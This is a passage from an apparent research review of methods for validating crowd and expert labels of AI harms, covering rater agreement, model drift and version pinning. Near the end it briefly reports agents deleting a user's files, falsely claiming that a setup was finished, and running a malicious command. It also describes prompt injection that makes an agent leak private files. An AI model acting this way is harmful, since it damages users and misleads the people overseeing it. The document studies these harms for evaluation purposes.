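Before comparing a crowd with experts, it helps to know whether people who didn't write a set of categories can apply them. AIAAIC, a public database of AI incidents, has a taxonomy whose "crowdsourced annotation testing" didn't answer this question, because the annotators were the volunteers who were developing the taxonomy. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy* reports that more than 25 people had joined this group since June 2023, including journalists, lawyers, sociologists and computer scientists.

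Between February and April 2024, the group made over 1,000 annotations on 39 incidents in nine rounds. Annotators chose harms from menus that displayed the definitions and marked each harm as actual or potential. A program calculated Krippendorff's alpha for every incident and drew a diagram of the answers. The group then discussed the incidents they disagreed on and revised the definitions week by week.

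The paper doesn't report the alpha values, the agreement for each category, or what the group changed. Outside experts had commented on an earlier draft, but the paper doesn't describe their corrections. It says that nobody outside the group had yet tested the taxonomy. People who meet every fortnight to discuss definitions will probably come to agree on them, even if the written text would still confuse someone outside the group.

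A stricter test needs new annotators, new cases and separate results for each category. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), which classifies how chatbots respond when users disagree with them, comes closer to this. A second expert labelled 100 responses without seeing the first expert's labels. The two experts agreed on 77.5% of labels overall, with a kappa of 0.58. Kappa was 0.91 for explicit apologies but only 0.54 for what happened to the chatbot's original claim. Researchers can use these separate figures to see which definition needs work.

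### Validating a proposal that has no reference label

When no expert has yet labelled any cases of a proposed harm, researchers can still ask for the opinion of experts who don't know where the proposal came from, check whether other people rediscover the harm, and run tests written for it.

The organiser would give each expert a definition of the proposed category and several full conversations, without revealing whether a crowd or a specialist had proposed it. The organiser should mix the proposal with established categories and some deliberately empty ones, such as "the chatbot is unpleasant". Each expert would answer separately whether the harm is plausible, whether it fits a category on a named list, and which of the conversations contain it. If the experts approve the empty categories as readily as the real ones, their approval is little evidence that the proposed category is sound.

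Experts may also fail to reach a verdict. In *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025), three experts reviewed 101 cases where a language model and the original human annotators gave different labels for distorted patterns of thinking. Each expert chose the model's label and the human label almost equally often, and one expert rejected both in 45% of cases. The researchers concluded that the review couldn't show which labels were better. A split like this is a reason to clarify a proposed harm and review it again rather than reject it.

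Rediscovery is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on an expert's first reaction. A second crowd reads new conversations of the same kind, without hints, and describes any harms in its own words. Someone who doesn't know the original proposal sorts the descriptions into groups, and another person checks whether any group matches the proposal.

A match is more informative than a failure to match. If each reader has a 2% chance of noticing and describing a harm, a crowd of 25 has only a 40% chance of rediscovering it (1 − 0.98²⁵), so an organiser learns very little when a crowd that size misses it. The chance rises to 87% with 100 readers and about 95% with 150.

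The two groups must also be independent of each other. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy* compares its nine harm types with eight other taxonomies. Seven of the eight include psychological harm, while only three include environmental harm. The AIAAIC group had reviewed existing taxonomies before writing its own, so these matches can't be counted as independent rediscoveries. Grief over discontinued AI companions has better support because it appeared in both surveys of Replika users and Reddit posts, although news coverage may have influenced both.

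The third kind of evidence comes from writing prompts for the proposed category and testing whether models fail them. Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2026) did this in *CAREBench* for risks to children that come before any explicit abuse, such as helping an adult win a child's trust or deepening a child's emotional dependence on a chatbot. They argue that earlier tests concentrated on sexual abuse material. Their 500 prompts cover twelve risk areas, and seven leading models gave unacceptable responses to between 2% and 58% of the prompts.

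Krishna-Kumar and colleagues also checked that the prompts were realistic, since a model's failure on an absurd request means little. A clinical psychologist rated 73% of the prompts they reviewed as very realistic and 88% as very plausible, and the team revised the ones the psychologist flagged. A specialist who works with abused children reviewed the prompts about grooming. For most of the other areas, 30 parents judged whether the models' responses were acceptable.

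CAREBench illustrates the method, but its risk areas came from published research rather than from a crowd, and language models wrote the prompts. Some of the areas, such as scams and malware, were already familiar. To show that a new category adds something, a tester would need to find models that pass the existing tests but fail the new prompts.

For example, a tester could run the one-sided script of ten exchanges about the sister 100 times on a model that does well on AILuminate. In a second script, the user would report the same grievances but also explain what the sister had said. If the model suggested breaking off contact in 20 runs of the first script and one of the second, it would be relying too heavily on a one-sided account.

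That result would show what the model does, but not that the behavior is harmful. Some people are right to break off contact with a relative, and a chatbot that always defended the absent person could keep someone in an abusive family. Family therapists and people who have been through such a break would need to read the conversations and judge where encouragement became harmful. Passing every run would not disprove the harm either, because the script might be unrealistic or a later version of the model might have fixed the problem.

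If a proposal passes these tests, experts can write rules for it and label the first reference sample. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on training language models, recommends checking draft guidelines against a list of common gaps before any expert starts labelling. This saves expensive expert time, and it matters for the later steps because a crowd can't match expert labels that contradict each other.

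## Disagreement among raters and among experts

Scoring a crowd against expert labels assumes that another expert would have given nearly the same labels. If experts disagree, a crowd can score badly just because the researcher asked one expert instead of another. Whether expert labels are a suitable standard therefore depends on how much experts agree and what they disagree about.

### What 637 raters wrote about images

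The comments raters leave with their scores can reveal why they disagree. In *Just a Strange Pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) read the comments of 637 people on Prolific who had rated a set of 1,000 AI-generated images. Rastogi and colleagues had already compared these people's ratings with those of trained raters.

The raters came in roughly equal numbers from 30 groups defined by gender, age and ethnicity, and needed no special knowledge. Each saw about 50 images with the prompts used to generate them, and scored how harmful they found each image and how harmful they thought other people would find it. They then gave a reason (violence, sexual content, stereotypes or hate, or some other harm) and could add a comment. Their overall agreement score was only 0.24, partly because the researchers had favoured images on which earlier raters had disagreed.

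Raters left comments on about 17% of the ratings, for a total of 5,372 comments. A third of the raters wrote none, while 90 raters (14%) wrote more than 20 each and supplied at least 35% of the total. Wang and colleagues started with the images that had drawn the most comments and worked down, grouping comments by theme as they read. They could easily have missed a harm that only one person mentioned.

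Many comments described emotions. Words for fear appeared 233 times. Nearly half of these were about violent images, but the next largest share concerned images the rater had marked as not harmful. Other raters imagined what might happen next, such as a child falling from a railing, or thought of people the image might upset, such as survivors of the 11 September attacks. Some judged the prompt as well as the image. One wrote, "The image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is."

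Wang and colleagues also used GPT-4o to look for moral reasons in comments, and it found them in 24.4%. Raters agreed less about images whose comments mentioned preventing harm to others, or "purity", a concern with contamination and disgust. The purity result is weak because GPT-4o was bad at recognising purity. In a test on Reddit posts labelled by trained people, it found only 20% of the posts about purity, and only 31% of the posts it labelled as purity were labelled correctly.

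### Missing categories and different thresholds

Wang and colleagues conclude that standard safety categories miss much of raters' reasoning. The comments support this, but a reason that the form doesn't record does not necessarily point to a missing harm category. A rater may object to something the form already covers because they have a lower threshold for calling it harmful.

| What raters objected to | Does the form cover it? | What the comments point to |
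|---|---|---|
| Red paint on a sleeping man that looks like blood | Yes, as violence | A different threshold |
| A secretary posing provocatively on a table | Yes, as sexual content and as a stereotype | Uncertainty about which harm matters more |
| A harmless picture from a racist prompt | No, the form asks about the picture | Uncertainty about what to judge |
| Distorted faces that frighten people | Only as "other" | A possible missing category |
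| A child hanging from a railing or roof | Only as "other", unless it counts as violence | A possible missing category |

The picture of red paint received 28 votes for violence and four for "not harmful". These raters needed a rule about whether to judge what a picture appears to show or what the prompt asked for, rather than a new category.

Distorted faces come closer to being a new category. They do not fall under violence or sexual content, and a tester could request ordinary portraits and count the frightening ones. But developers usually treat distortion as a quality problem, and Wang and colleagues expect many such problems to disappear as image generators improve. The child on the railing is a stronger candidate for a new category, because a sharper picture would show the same danger. An expert would still have to define the harm, which might be distress to the viewer or the risk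 that another child copies the stunt.

The form probably failed to capture other candidates for new categories. Raters who chose "other harm" were the most likely to have a missing category in mind, and the form asked them to explain. But Wang and colleagues found comments with only about 13% of these answers, compared with 20% to 23% for the preset categories.

### PluriHarms and the borderline cases

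Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PLURIHARMS*, built a set of prompts specifically to study disagreement. They wanted the prompts to vary along two axes, one from benign to harmful and the other from agreement to disagreement, and chose them in three steps:

1. They took 5,692 prompts from an existing safety test and had a language model write 11 versions of each, from completely benign to unmistakably harmful. This produced 62,612 prompts.
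2. Two other models identified the harmful actions, harmful effects and human values that each prompt involved.
3. A program selected 150 prompts that covered these features as evenly as possible. It aimed to take 64% of them from the three middle levels of harm and only 1% from each extreme.

The researchers could set the harm level of the prompts in advance but had no ratings yet, so they used the middle levels as a stand-in for disagreement. This worked fairly well, since the 100 US residents on Prolific who rated every prompt on a scale from 0 to 100 disagreed most about those in the middle to moderately high range. The raters saw no replies, so the results measure what people consider harmful to ask, which may differ from what they consider harmful in an answer.

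Prompt content explained about 27% of the variation in ratings. Prompts involving harm to children, self-harm or crime received higher scores, while those involving psychological or social harm received lower ones. Raters who notice a harm like the one in the complaint about the sister may therefore still consider it minor.

Raters' traits explained only about 2% of the variation in scores, or 7% when the researchers allowed for combinations of traits. Scores were higher among people who had experienced more online abuse or used social media more often, and lower among men, liberals and people with more education. Ethnicity, religion and income did not predict scores by themselves, although ethnicity and politics slightly changed how much weight people gave to harm to children. A crowd balanced by demographic group will therefore capture only a small part of the disagreement in a task like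 this.

Traits account for only a small share of the disagreement, but the rest is probably not random. Li and colleagues gave 100 of one person's ratings to GPT-4.1 and had it predict that person's other 50. The average error was about 20 points, compared with about 25 when the model had the crowd's average ratings instead. A person's earlier answers would not have helped if her differences from the crowd were random. Some of the improvement may come from habits such as avoiding the top of the scale, which are consistent but have nothing to do with harm.

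### How far psychiatrists agree

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 answers from four chatbots to invented mental-health messages. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes discussing the scales and practising together. Each rated every answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, without knowing which model had written it.

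The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the answers. An ICC below 0.40 conventionally counts as poor agreement.

| Quality | ICC, one psychiatrist | ICC, average of three | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.09 | 0.22 | −0.20 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.16 | 0.37 | −0.01 |
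| Severity of harm | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| Correctness | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| Active listening | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.21 |

Anthropic's crowd reviewers agreed better than this, though on the simpler question of whether an attack had succeeded.

The figures are low partly because an ICC falls when the answers are much alike, just as kappa falls when harm is rare. If real differences between answers contribute 0.2 to the variance and disagreement among the psychiatrists contributes 0.8, the ICC is 0.2. If the real differences contributed four times as much and the disagreement stayed the same, the ICC would be 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.8) = 0.5. The psychiatrists' scores typically deviated by about half a point on the five-point scale, which looks less alarming than the ICC.

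Jafari and colleagues stress that psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. In their data, however, the average deviation was marginally highest for hallucinations, at 0.60 points, about the same as for suicidal thoughts and slightly higher than for self-harm (0.57). It was lowest for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), at 0.46. The differences are small, but the psychiatrists were least consistent in rating some of the answers that could cause the most harm.

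The psychiatrists disagreed about boundaries because they applied different standards. One gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, reserving high marks for those in which the chatbot said it was an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the chatbot did not present its answer as therapy and suggested professional help. Jafari and colleagues consider this a conflict of values that no clearer scale could resolve. But a developer could replace the scale with two factual questions: whether the chatbot said it was an AI, and whether it recommended professional help. The psychiatrists would probably give the same answers to both, and would then disagree only about which statement should be compulsory.

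In interviews, the three described different priorities. One looked first for direct harm. Another asked whether the person would go on to seek help, since someone who receives a safe but cold answer may close the chat and not try again. The third emphasised the user's culture and circumstances. These are plausible reasons for the scores, but three people are too few to show whether the differences reflect schools of thought or personal habits. The paper is also unclear about the harm scores, since it describes 5 as the best rating on every scale but later treats high harm scores as meaning more harm.

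More psychiatrists would make the average steadier. The standard formula is:

reliability of the average = n × ICC / (1 + (n − 1) × ICC)

It would take 14 psychiatrists rating severity of harm, or 32 rating boundaries, for their average ratings to reach a reliability of 0.75, which researchers conventionally call excellent. A second panel of the same size would produce similar averages, but those averages could still reflect a standard that no panel member holds.

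Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to declare their approach before they rate anything, and having chatbots act more cautiously where experts disagree. Declaring an approach is easy and useful. Extra caution is not entirely neutral, though, because the psychiatrist who worried about cold answers might regard it as itself a failure.

Before using one psychiatrist's labels to judge a crowd, a researcher should check how well a second psychiatrist's labels match them. If the crowd's labels match equally well, its disagreements with the first psychiatrist are not evidence that it lacks expertise.

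### How red-teamers decide what counts as harm

Comparable agreement figures for professional red-teamers are hard to find. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) instead reports interviews with 22 people who had created or reused collections of attack prompts. All had a background in computer science, fifteen were PhD students, and only three came from industry, so the interviews are better evidence about academic research than about testing inside AI companies.

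Alvarado Garcia and colleagues argue that testers construct harmfulness through their choice of prompts, categories and metrics, rather than discovering it as a fixed property. One interviewee filled his test mostly with requests for illegal advice, because he considered fake news about celebrities less serious. Another collected social stigmas from papers and conversations, then kept only those that seemed reasonable to his team and to people living in the United States. A third removed 100 copyright prompts from a published test because he disagreed with their labels. People who reused a dataset usually adopted its harm categories too, and rarely questioned them.

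The interviewees also faced a problem that arises in automatic evaluation of attack success, where metrics can differ on whether to count bomb-making instructions that could not work. Local law also affects classification. A researcher working abroad was unsure how to classify prompts about smoking cannabis because the law in his home country treated it differently.

These examples show convincingly that test results depend on people's choices, but not that all harm does. A working recipe for poison gas is dangerous whatever metric the tester uses. One of the 22 interviewees said that judging such a recipe takes professionals, yet none of them had worked on red-teaming with an expert from outside computer science. Judging these recipes requires more expertise, but the list of stigmas would benefit much more from people who live in other countries or face the stigmas themselves than from another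 computer scientist in the same country.

### Noise or information

On one view, disagreement is noise. A correct label exists, and raters miss it because they are careless, poorly trained or working from a vague definition. The remedy is to train them, improve the definitions, and drop any question they still disagree on.

In *TherapyGym* (2026), a project on training therapy chatbots, two people scored a fifth of the conversations on a cognitive therapy scale. The researchers then excluded two qualities with agreement or correlation of 0.35 or less. These were the use of therapeutic techniques and "guided discovery", in which a therapist's questions help patients reach their own conclusions. The remaining scores are more consistent, but a chatbot trained on them is not rewarded for two important skills.

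Wang, Li, Jafari and their colleagues all take the opposing view that disagreement contains information that a majority vote discards. In Adversarial Nibbler, for example, a majority vote would have removed almost every report of a stereotype.

Both views describe some real disagreements, and a researcher can partly separate them by asking the same people to rate the same outputs again a few weeks later. Ratings that change at random are noise. If the ratings are stable, the researcher can clarify the definition and ask once more. Disagreement that then disappears probably came from the wording, and any that remains is more likely to reflect different knowledge or values. Jafari and colleagues couldn't distinguish noise from stable disagreement in this way because each psychiatrist rated each answer only once.

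### A wrong drug dose

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much fever medicine to give a toddler, and a misplaced decimal point makes the recommended dose ten times too high. Of 100 crowd raters, 85 approve the answer because it is clear and kind and suggests calling a doctor. The other 15, including two nurses, object. A pharmacist checks the dose against the child's weight and a reference table and finds the mistake.

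The noise view is right about the label, because only one label is correct and the votes of the 85 people who missed it are no reason to doubt the pharmacist. But the nurses' objections were valuable. With a low threshold for expert review, they would have been enough to send the AI's answer to the pharmacist, whereas a majority vote would have passed it.

The pharmacist's judgment is a good standard mainly because another pharmacist can repeat the check. A professional qualification is not enough. The psychiatrists were also qualified, but their ICC on correctness was only 0.20. One told the researchers, "There's no blood test for a good response." The pharmacist also has authority only on whether the dose is wrong, not on whether chatbots should give doses to worried parents at all.

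### A demeaning image

One image in Wang and colleagues' study came from a prompt that used the N-word. Every Black rater labelled the image safe, and every other rater labelled it unsafe. About 32 people rated each image, so probably only six or seven of them were Black. A majority vote would have labelled the image unsafe by a wide margin and hidden the racial split.

Wang and colleagues don't explain the difference. The other raters may have reacted to the slur in the prompt, while the Black raters judged the picture. If so, a specialist who knew the company's rule on slurs could have made the same mistake as the majority. The people a slur targets may be better at telling whether a picture demeans them.

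This does not mean that people are generally more sensitive to pictures of their own group. Most raters thought the images would harm others more than themselves, and this gap was smaller for women than for men. When Wang and colleagues removed the 350 sexual and gender-related images, the difference between women and men barely changed. They found the same pattern for non-White and White raters after removing 200 images about race and nationality. The case for matching raters to the group depicted, as STAR did, therefore rests on the raters' knowledge of particular words, symbols and customs, such as the taboo on fishing on Tuesdays that the students in Ghana recognised.

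Members of a group also disagree with one another. The most cohesive group that Rastogi and colleagues found was Black raters aged 18 to 27, who agreed with each other about 1.4 times as much as with everyone else. If their agreement with outsiders was close to the overall score of 0.24, their agreement with each other was only about 0.33. A specialist can also know things that the people depicted do not, such as the history of a racist caricature that a 20-year-old has never seen.

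For such images, a developer should separately report the answers of the people depicted, keep their comments, and consult a specialist on history and symbols. Someone must then decide whether the model should produce the image. That decision is a policy, and recording it as a correct answer would make later raters who disagree look mistaken.

The complaint about the sister involves both kinds of question. Anyone who reads the conversation can check whether the chatbot ever asked for the sister's side, and raters who get this wrong have made a mistake. It is harder to say whether the chatbot should have encouraged the woman to keep her distance, and family therapists might disagree about that much as the psychiatrists did. A reference label can settle the first question, but for the second the developer should publish the range of answers and the reasons for them.

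## How changing models affect reliability

Raters who disagree about a stored transcript can reread it, but a developer who wants to know whether a chatbot has become safer has to collect new outputs. By then, other things may have changed too, such as the raters. Suppose crowd raters judge 12% of a chatbot's replies harmful in January, and a new crowd judges 6% harmful in June. The chatbot may have improved much less than this halving suggests.

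### Four sources of change

The developer may have retrained the model or altered the filters around it. June's raters may be more lenient than January's. The people who write the prompts may have learned new attacks or lost interest in old ones. The definition of harm may also have changed, for example because the developer added a category or rewrote a rule.

A developer who kept January's transcripts can begin to separate these causes by mixing some of them, with the dates removed, into June's. In this example, June's raters judge 9% of the January transcripts harmful. The developer also sends January's prompts to the June model, and the same raters judge 8% of its replies harmful.

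| Transcripts | January's raters | June's raters |
|---|---|---|
| January's prompts, January's model | 12% | 9% |
| January's prompts, June's model | not rated | 8% |
| June's prompts, June's model | not rated | 6% |

January's transcripts are the same text in both columns, so the fall from 12% to 9% comes from the raters. The other three points come from the new outputs:

12 − 6 = (12 − 9) + (9 − 6) = 3 points from the raters + 3 points from the new outputs

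Of the three points from the new outputs, one is due to the model (9 to 8) and two are due to the change in prompts (8 to 6). Without this breakdown, the developer might have attributed all six points to the model.

This assumes that both crowds used the same definition of harm. If June's raters used a new one, the three points attributed to them would include the effect of the new definition. The developer could separate the two effects by having half of June's raters apply the old definition to January's transcripts.

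The even split between raters and outputs also depends on using June's raters to measure the change in outputs. They flagged three quarters as many of January's transcripts as January's raters did. If that ratio also held for June's transcripts, January's raters would have flagged 8% of them, and the new outputs would account for four of the six points. Under that assumption, either group would find a third fewer harmful replies in June's outputs than in January's, so the relative change doesn't depend on which raters are used.

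Small samples can make these changes hard to detect. With 1,000 transcripts in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the fall from 9% to 6% runs from about 0.7 to 5.3 percentage points. With 200 in each, it runs from a rise of about two points to a fall of about eight, so the developer couldn't tell whether the outputs had improved.

### How to make two rounds comparable

A pinned version is a model name that is supposed to refer to one fixed version. Researchers can use it to send new prompts to an old model only while the company still offers that model. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026. If someone first describes a harm after the old model has gone, stored transcripts are the only way to check whether that model did the same thing. The transcripts need to include the whole conversation, which is two months of messages for the woman whose chatbot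 turned her against her sister, as well as the date, the version and the settings.

Anchor items are a small set of transcripts that every new crowd rates among its other work. They should include borderline cases, because nearly all raters will flag instructions for a bomb even if they have become more lenient. If harm ratings of the anchors fall by a quarter, the developer has reason to suspect that the raters have changed before concluding that the model has improved.

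Repeated prompts do a similar job for the model. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, recommends testing every update on a fixed set of requests and a fresh one. The fixed set makes versions comparable, while the fresh set can expose a model that has improved only on familiar prompts. *RADE* measures drift as the share of requests that two versions handle differently, for instance because one answers and the other refuses:

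drift = requests with a different outcome / all requests

This can reveal changes that the harmful share doesn't show. Suppose a fixed set of 1,000 prompts produces 90 harmful replies before an update and 60 after it. The update may have fixed 30 replies and broken none, for a drift of 3%. Or it may have fixed 60 and broken 30, for a drift of 9%. The harmful share falls by the same amount in both cases, but in the second the developer has 30 new failures to investigate. According to *RADE*, the measure misses changes within the same type of outcome. If it records only whether a chatbot answered, it won't detect that the chatbot has started recommending a dangerous dose.

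Measuring drift also requires sending each prompt several times, because chatbots normally choose their words partly at random. If a model gives a harmful reply to a certain prompt 30% of the time, two tries will produce different outcomes 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7), even if the model has not changed. With 50 tries before an update and 50 after it, a researcher can compare the rates of harmful replies.

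### Evidence that models drift

The best-known early study, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT. When asked whether 1,000 numbers were prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. Half the numbers were prime, and the June version of GPT-4 scored about 50% by calling almost every number composite. It had also stopped working through the problem step by step when asked to. The fall therefore reflects a change in how GPT-4 responded to that prompt more than a change in its mathematical ability. Similarly, an attack that relies on a particular wording can stop working even though the model can still produce the harmful output.

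GPT-4 also became less willing to answer sensitive questions. A researcher who counted harmful replies in March and June could have found fewer in June even if the raters' standards had not changed.

Random variation explains little of the change. In another task, counting numbers with a certain property, 67.6% of GPT-4's answers differed between March and June. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) points out that when Chen and colleagues repeated the questions on the same version, only 2.8% or 7.0% of the answers differed. These models are now long out of date, but a study of drift still needs this kind of baseline.

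Two rounds of testing may be too few to show a trend. *ChatLog* (2023) tested ChatGPT month by month, and the model's score for recognising emotions in text went from 24.9% in June to 28.9% in July and 25.1% in September. A researcher who tested only in June and July would have reported an improvement that had almost disappeared by September.

More recent evidence comes from long conversations, where one would look for a harm like the sister's. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas for 20 turns. They counted harmful behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help. In August 2025, an earlier project using the same 14 opening prompts found about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour in GPT-5. Kirgis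 and colleagues tested GPT-5, still under that name, in October and found a similarly large difference in favour of helpful behaviour.

GPT-5 graded both rounds, so a change of human raters can't explain the reversal. A difference between the two teams' set-ups might, but this is less likely because GPT-4o's results stayed roughly the same. The name they used, "gpt-5-chat-latest", also indicated that the underlying model could change. Fourteen conversations per round are too few to measure exactly how much its behaviour changed.

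The study also found large differences between ways of accessing the same model. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API, the connection that software uses, as on the ChatGPT website. Most researchers test through the API, while most people who complain have used the website or an app. A developer who can't reproduce a complaint may be testing a different product from the one the person used.

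Announced updates can make a red-team finding outdated just as quickly. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) tested three successive OpenAI models with requests for harmful material that included the excuse "This is for a presentation". The table shows how often each model gave a harmful response.

| Subject | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 13% | 54% | 23% |
| Eating disorders | 34% | 83% | 52% |
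| Substance abuse | 45% | 69% | 43% |

A report on GPT-5 would have badly understated the risk of self-harm content in GPT-5.1, and a report on GPT-5.1 would have overstated it for GPT-5.2. The subjects also changed rank. Substance abuse had the highest rate in GPT-5 but the second highest in the next two models, so a developer who used the GPT-5 rates to set priorities for those models would have started with the wrong subject.

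### What a version name guarantees

Pinned versions should prevent silent updates, which are changes a company makes without announcing them. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that all nine AI companies it checked offered dated or otherwise versioned names, but none let outsiders verify that the model answering them was the one described in its safety report. A company can also change the filters or hidden instructions around a model without changing the model.

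Some model names don't refer to a fixed version. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten releases in nineteen months, so a researcher who recorded only that name couldn't tell later which model had produced a harmful reply. The hosting company Replicate, however, identifies each deployment by a code derived from its contents, so a researcher can check later whether the deployment has changed.

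Even a model version with a dated name may change. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment that measured how an AI evaluator influences the preferences of an agent that adapts to it. The experiment used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and was run eight times in May 2026 and eight times in June. The average effect was 1.18 in May and exactly zero in every June run. The paper calls a silent update the only plausible explanation. Chance is a poor explanation, but eight exact zeros could also come from a fault in the experiment's software or a change in how it read the replies. The experiment also did not measure harm. It is a reason to check pinned versions, but only weak evidence that they often change.

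Checking a model for changes can be very cheap. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to 189 online model services every hour for more than four months. They recorded the probabilities each model gave to possible first words or parts of words, rather than reading the replies. These probabilities vary even between identical requests, partly because the computer processes other people's requests at the same time, so the researchers looked for lasting shifts in the averages. They found nine likely changes across 14 services hosted by Fireworks. At GPT-4.1's prices, an hourly check would cost about 14 cents a year.

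Researchers could use this method to decide when to repeat their anchor prompts, which cost far more to run and rate. It detects that something has changed, but not whether the model has become more harmful, and replacing the hardware may also trigger it. It works only where the company reveals the probabilities, as 23% of the services on OpenRouter, a large gateway to AI models, did.

### When a harm has to repeat

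OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty takes run-to-run variation into account when it assesses reports of hijacked agents, such as an agent that follows instructions an attacker hid in a web page. According to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward*, the hijacking must be reproducible at least half of the time.

Suppose a web page makes an agent send the user's private files to a stranger once in every 100 visits. The report falls far below the threshold. Yet if agents visit the page 50,000 times a day, about 500 people a day have their files leaked. The threshold measures how reliably the attack works on one user, but the total damage also depends on how many users encounter it and how much it harms each one.

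If a failure occurs in 1% of tries, the reporter may not find it. Ten tries have only about a 10% chance of producing it at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰), and it takes about 300 tries to raise the chance to 95%. The company has the same difficulty in checking a repair, because ten clean runs would occur about 90% of the time even if the repair had no effect.

Companies have sensible reasons to set a threshold. Engineers need to see a problem before they can fix it, and a company can't run every doubtful report hundreds of times. For severe harms, though, a company could require a reproducible failure rate. If the reporter found ten leaks in 1,000 runs and the company found eight in another 1,000, the failure would be well established, even though nobody could predict which runs would leak.

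A group that tries to confirm a harm by voting can miss it in the same way. In the invented test of ten exchanges about the sister, the chatbot proposed breaking off contact in 20 of 100 runs. If five people each ran the script once, the chance that at least three of them would see the proposal is only about 6%. The organiser should pool their runs and report how often the proposal appears, and use voting only for questions about what a particular transcript contains.

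### When the categories themselves change

Using the same definition of harm makes two rounds comparable, but an old list of harms can miss those caused by a new product. Rowe and colleagues' Reddit data suggest how quickly this can happen. Posts about harms from AI agents rose steeply in early 2026, as companies released agents that could operate a user's computer. These posts grew faster than the collection as a whole, so the general increase in complaints about AI doesn't explain the rise.

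In one of these posts, a user returned to find that an agent had deleted their home directory. A harm list written for chatbots might have no category for this, because the damage came from the agent's action, and its written reply could still be polite.

Other harms come and go with company decisions. Posts about grief over AI companions surged in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and at first withdrew GPT-4o, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o permanently. Smaller surges followed changes at Character.AI, a companion service that introduced age restrictions in October 2025 and phased out older models the next spring. A survey taken between surges could easily have missed this harm. Such surges also make estimates of the number of unseen categories less reliable.

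One language model labelled the posts from every month, so a change of raters can't have produced the trends. But the choice of forums might have contributed, because Rowe and colleagues chose them by their posts from May and June 2026, the end of the period. That method would include agent forums that became busy in 2026, but might miss forums whose members had worried about AI in early 2025 and moved on. This could exaggerate the rise towards the end, but would not easily explain a surge in August 2025.

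More posts also don't mean that agents became more dangerous per task. If ten times as many people use agents, complaints could rise even as each agent becomes safer. The trend is a good reason to include agent harms on the list, but it is weak evidence of how often they occur.

Rowe and colleagues built their categories from all 18 months at once, so the list can't show when a category first became common enough to appear. Building a separate list from each half-year would show this. Creating the full taxonomy and assigning the posts to it cost only about $127 in computing, so this check would be affordable. Developers who then add a category should relabel their old transcripts with the new list. Otherwise the share of transcripts labeled harmful will rise on the day they add it, even if nothing else has changed.

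### Agent records as material for raters

Agents can also give raters much more to read. Suppose 1,200 agents in a security test break into a company's computers without permission and leave behind 70,000 messages and files. At one minute each, a single rater would need about 1,170 hours to read them, or 29 weeks of full-time work. Having three raters read each item would take about 3,500 hours in total.

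Even a crowd with enough time couldn't rely on voting on each message separately. One agent might post an address, another might ask which login works, and a third might report that it has copied a file. Each message could look harmless to a rater who sees nothing else. To recognise an attack, the rater has to connect the messages and know what the agents had permission to do. Judging some of the files would also take knowledge of computer security.

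An agent's account of its work can mislead raters as well. In one of the Reddit posts, an agent repeatedly told a user that a system was connected and fully set up, but it had never built the part that was supposed to run the system. In another, a coding assistant read an error message containing a malicious command and ran the command to fix the problem, which gave a hacker access to the computer. A rater who read only the conversation might approve both, so raters also need a record of what the agent did.

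Experts could divide such records into short episodes and explain the technical steps. Crowd raters could then answer concrete questions, such as whether the user asked the agent to delete the files and whether it reported the deletion honestly. Experts might choose only episodes that resemble harms they already know, so adding some episodes at random would give the crowd a chance to notice other harms.

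The measured rate of harm also depends on the unit of counting. Suppose an agent takes 500 steps to finish a task, and one of them deletes the user's files. The harm rate is 0.2% if the developer counts steps but 100% if the developer counts tasks. A developer who counted steps in January and tasks in June could therefore report a large rise in harm even if the agent's behavior hadn't changed.

### Raters who use chatbots themselves

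Some crowd raters now ask a chatbot to write their answers, so crowds are changing along with the models they judge. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026 for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowds, 44 said they had seen signs of language model use in the data.

That figure is the share of researchers who noticed the problem, not the share of workers who use chatbots. Researchers who worried about it may have been more likely to take the survey, while others may have had such answers in their data without realising. The signs are also unreliable. The two most common were a style that resembled AI writing and unusually fast completion, but a fluent writer can produce the first and a hurried worker the second. Velutharambath and colleagues cite a study in which 34% of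 participants on Prolific admitted using language models for open-ended questions. In their own survey, nine researchers said they had used AI for some of their answers.

The clearest warning for harm discovery came from the 14 researchers who had noticed very similar answers from different workers. Majority votes and rediscovery tests both depend on people making separate judgements. Suppose 10 of 25 raters copy the same chatbot's answer, and the other 15 work independently. Among the 300 possible pairs of raters, 45 pairs then share all their errors, for an average correlation of 0.15. The formula for the effective number of raters gives:

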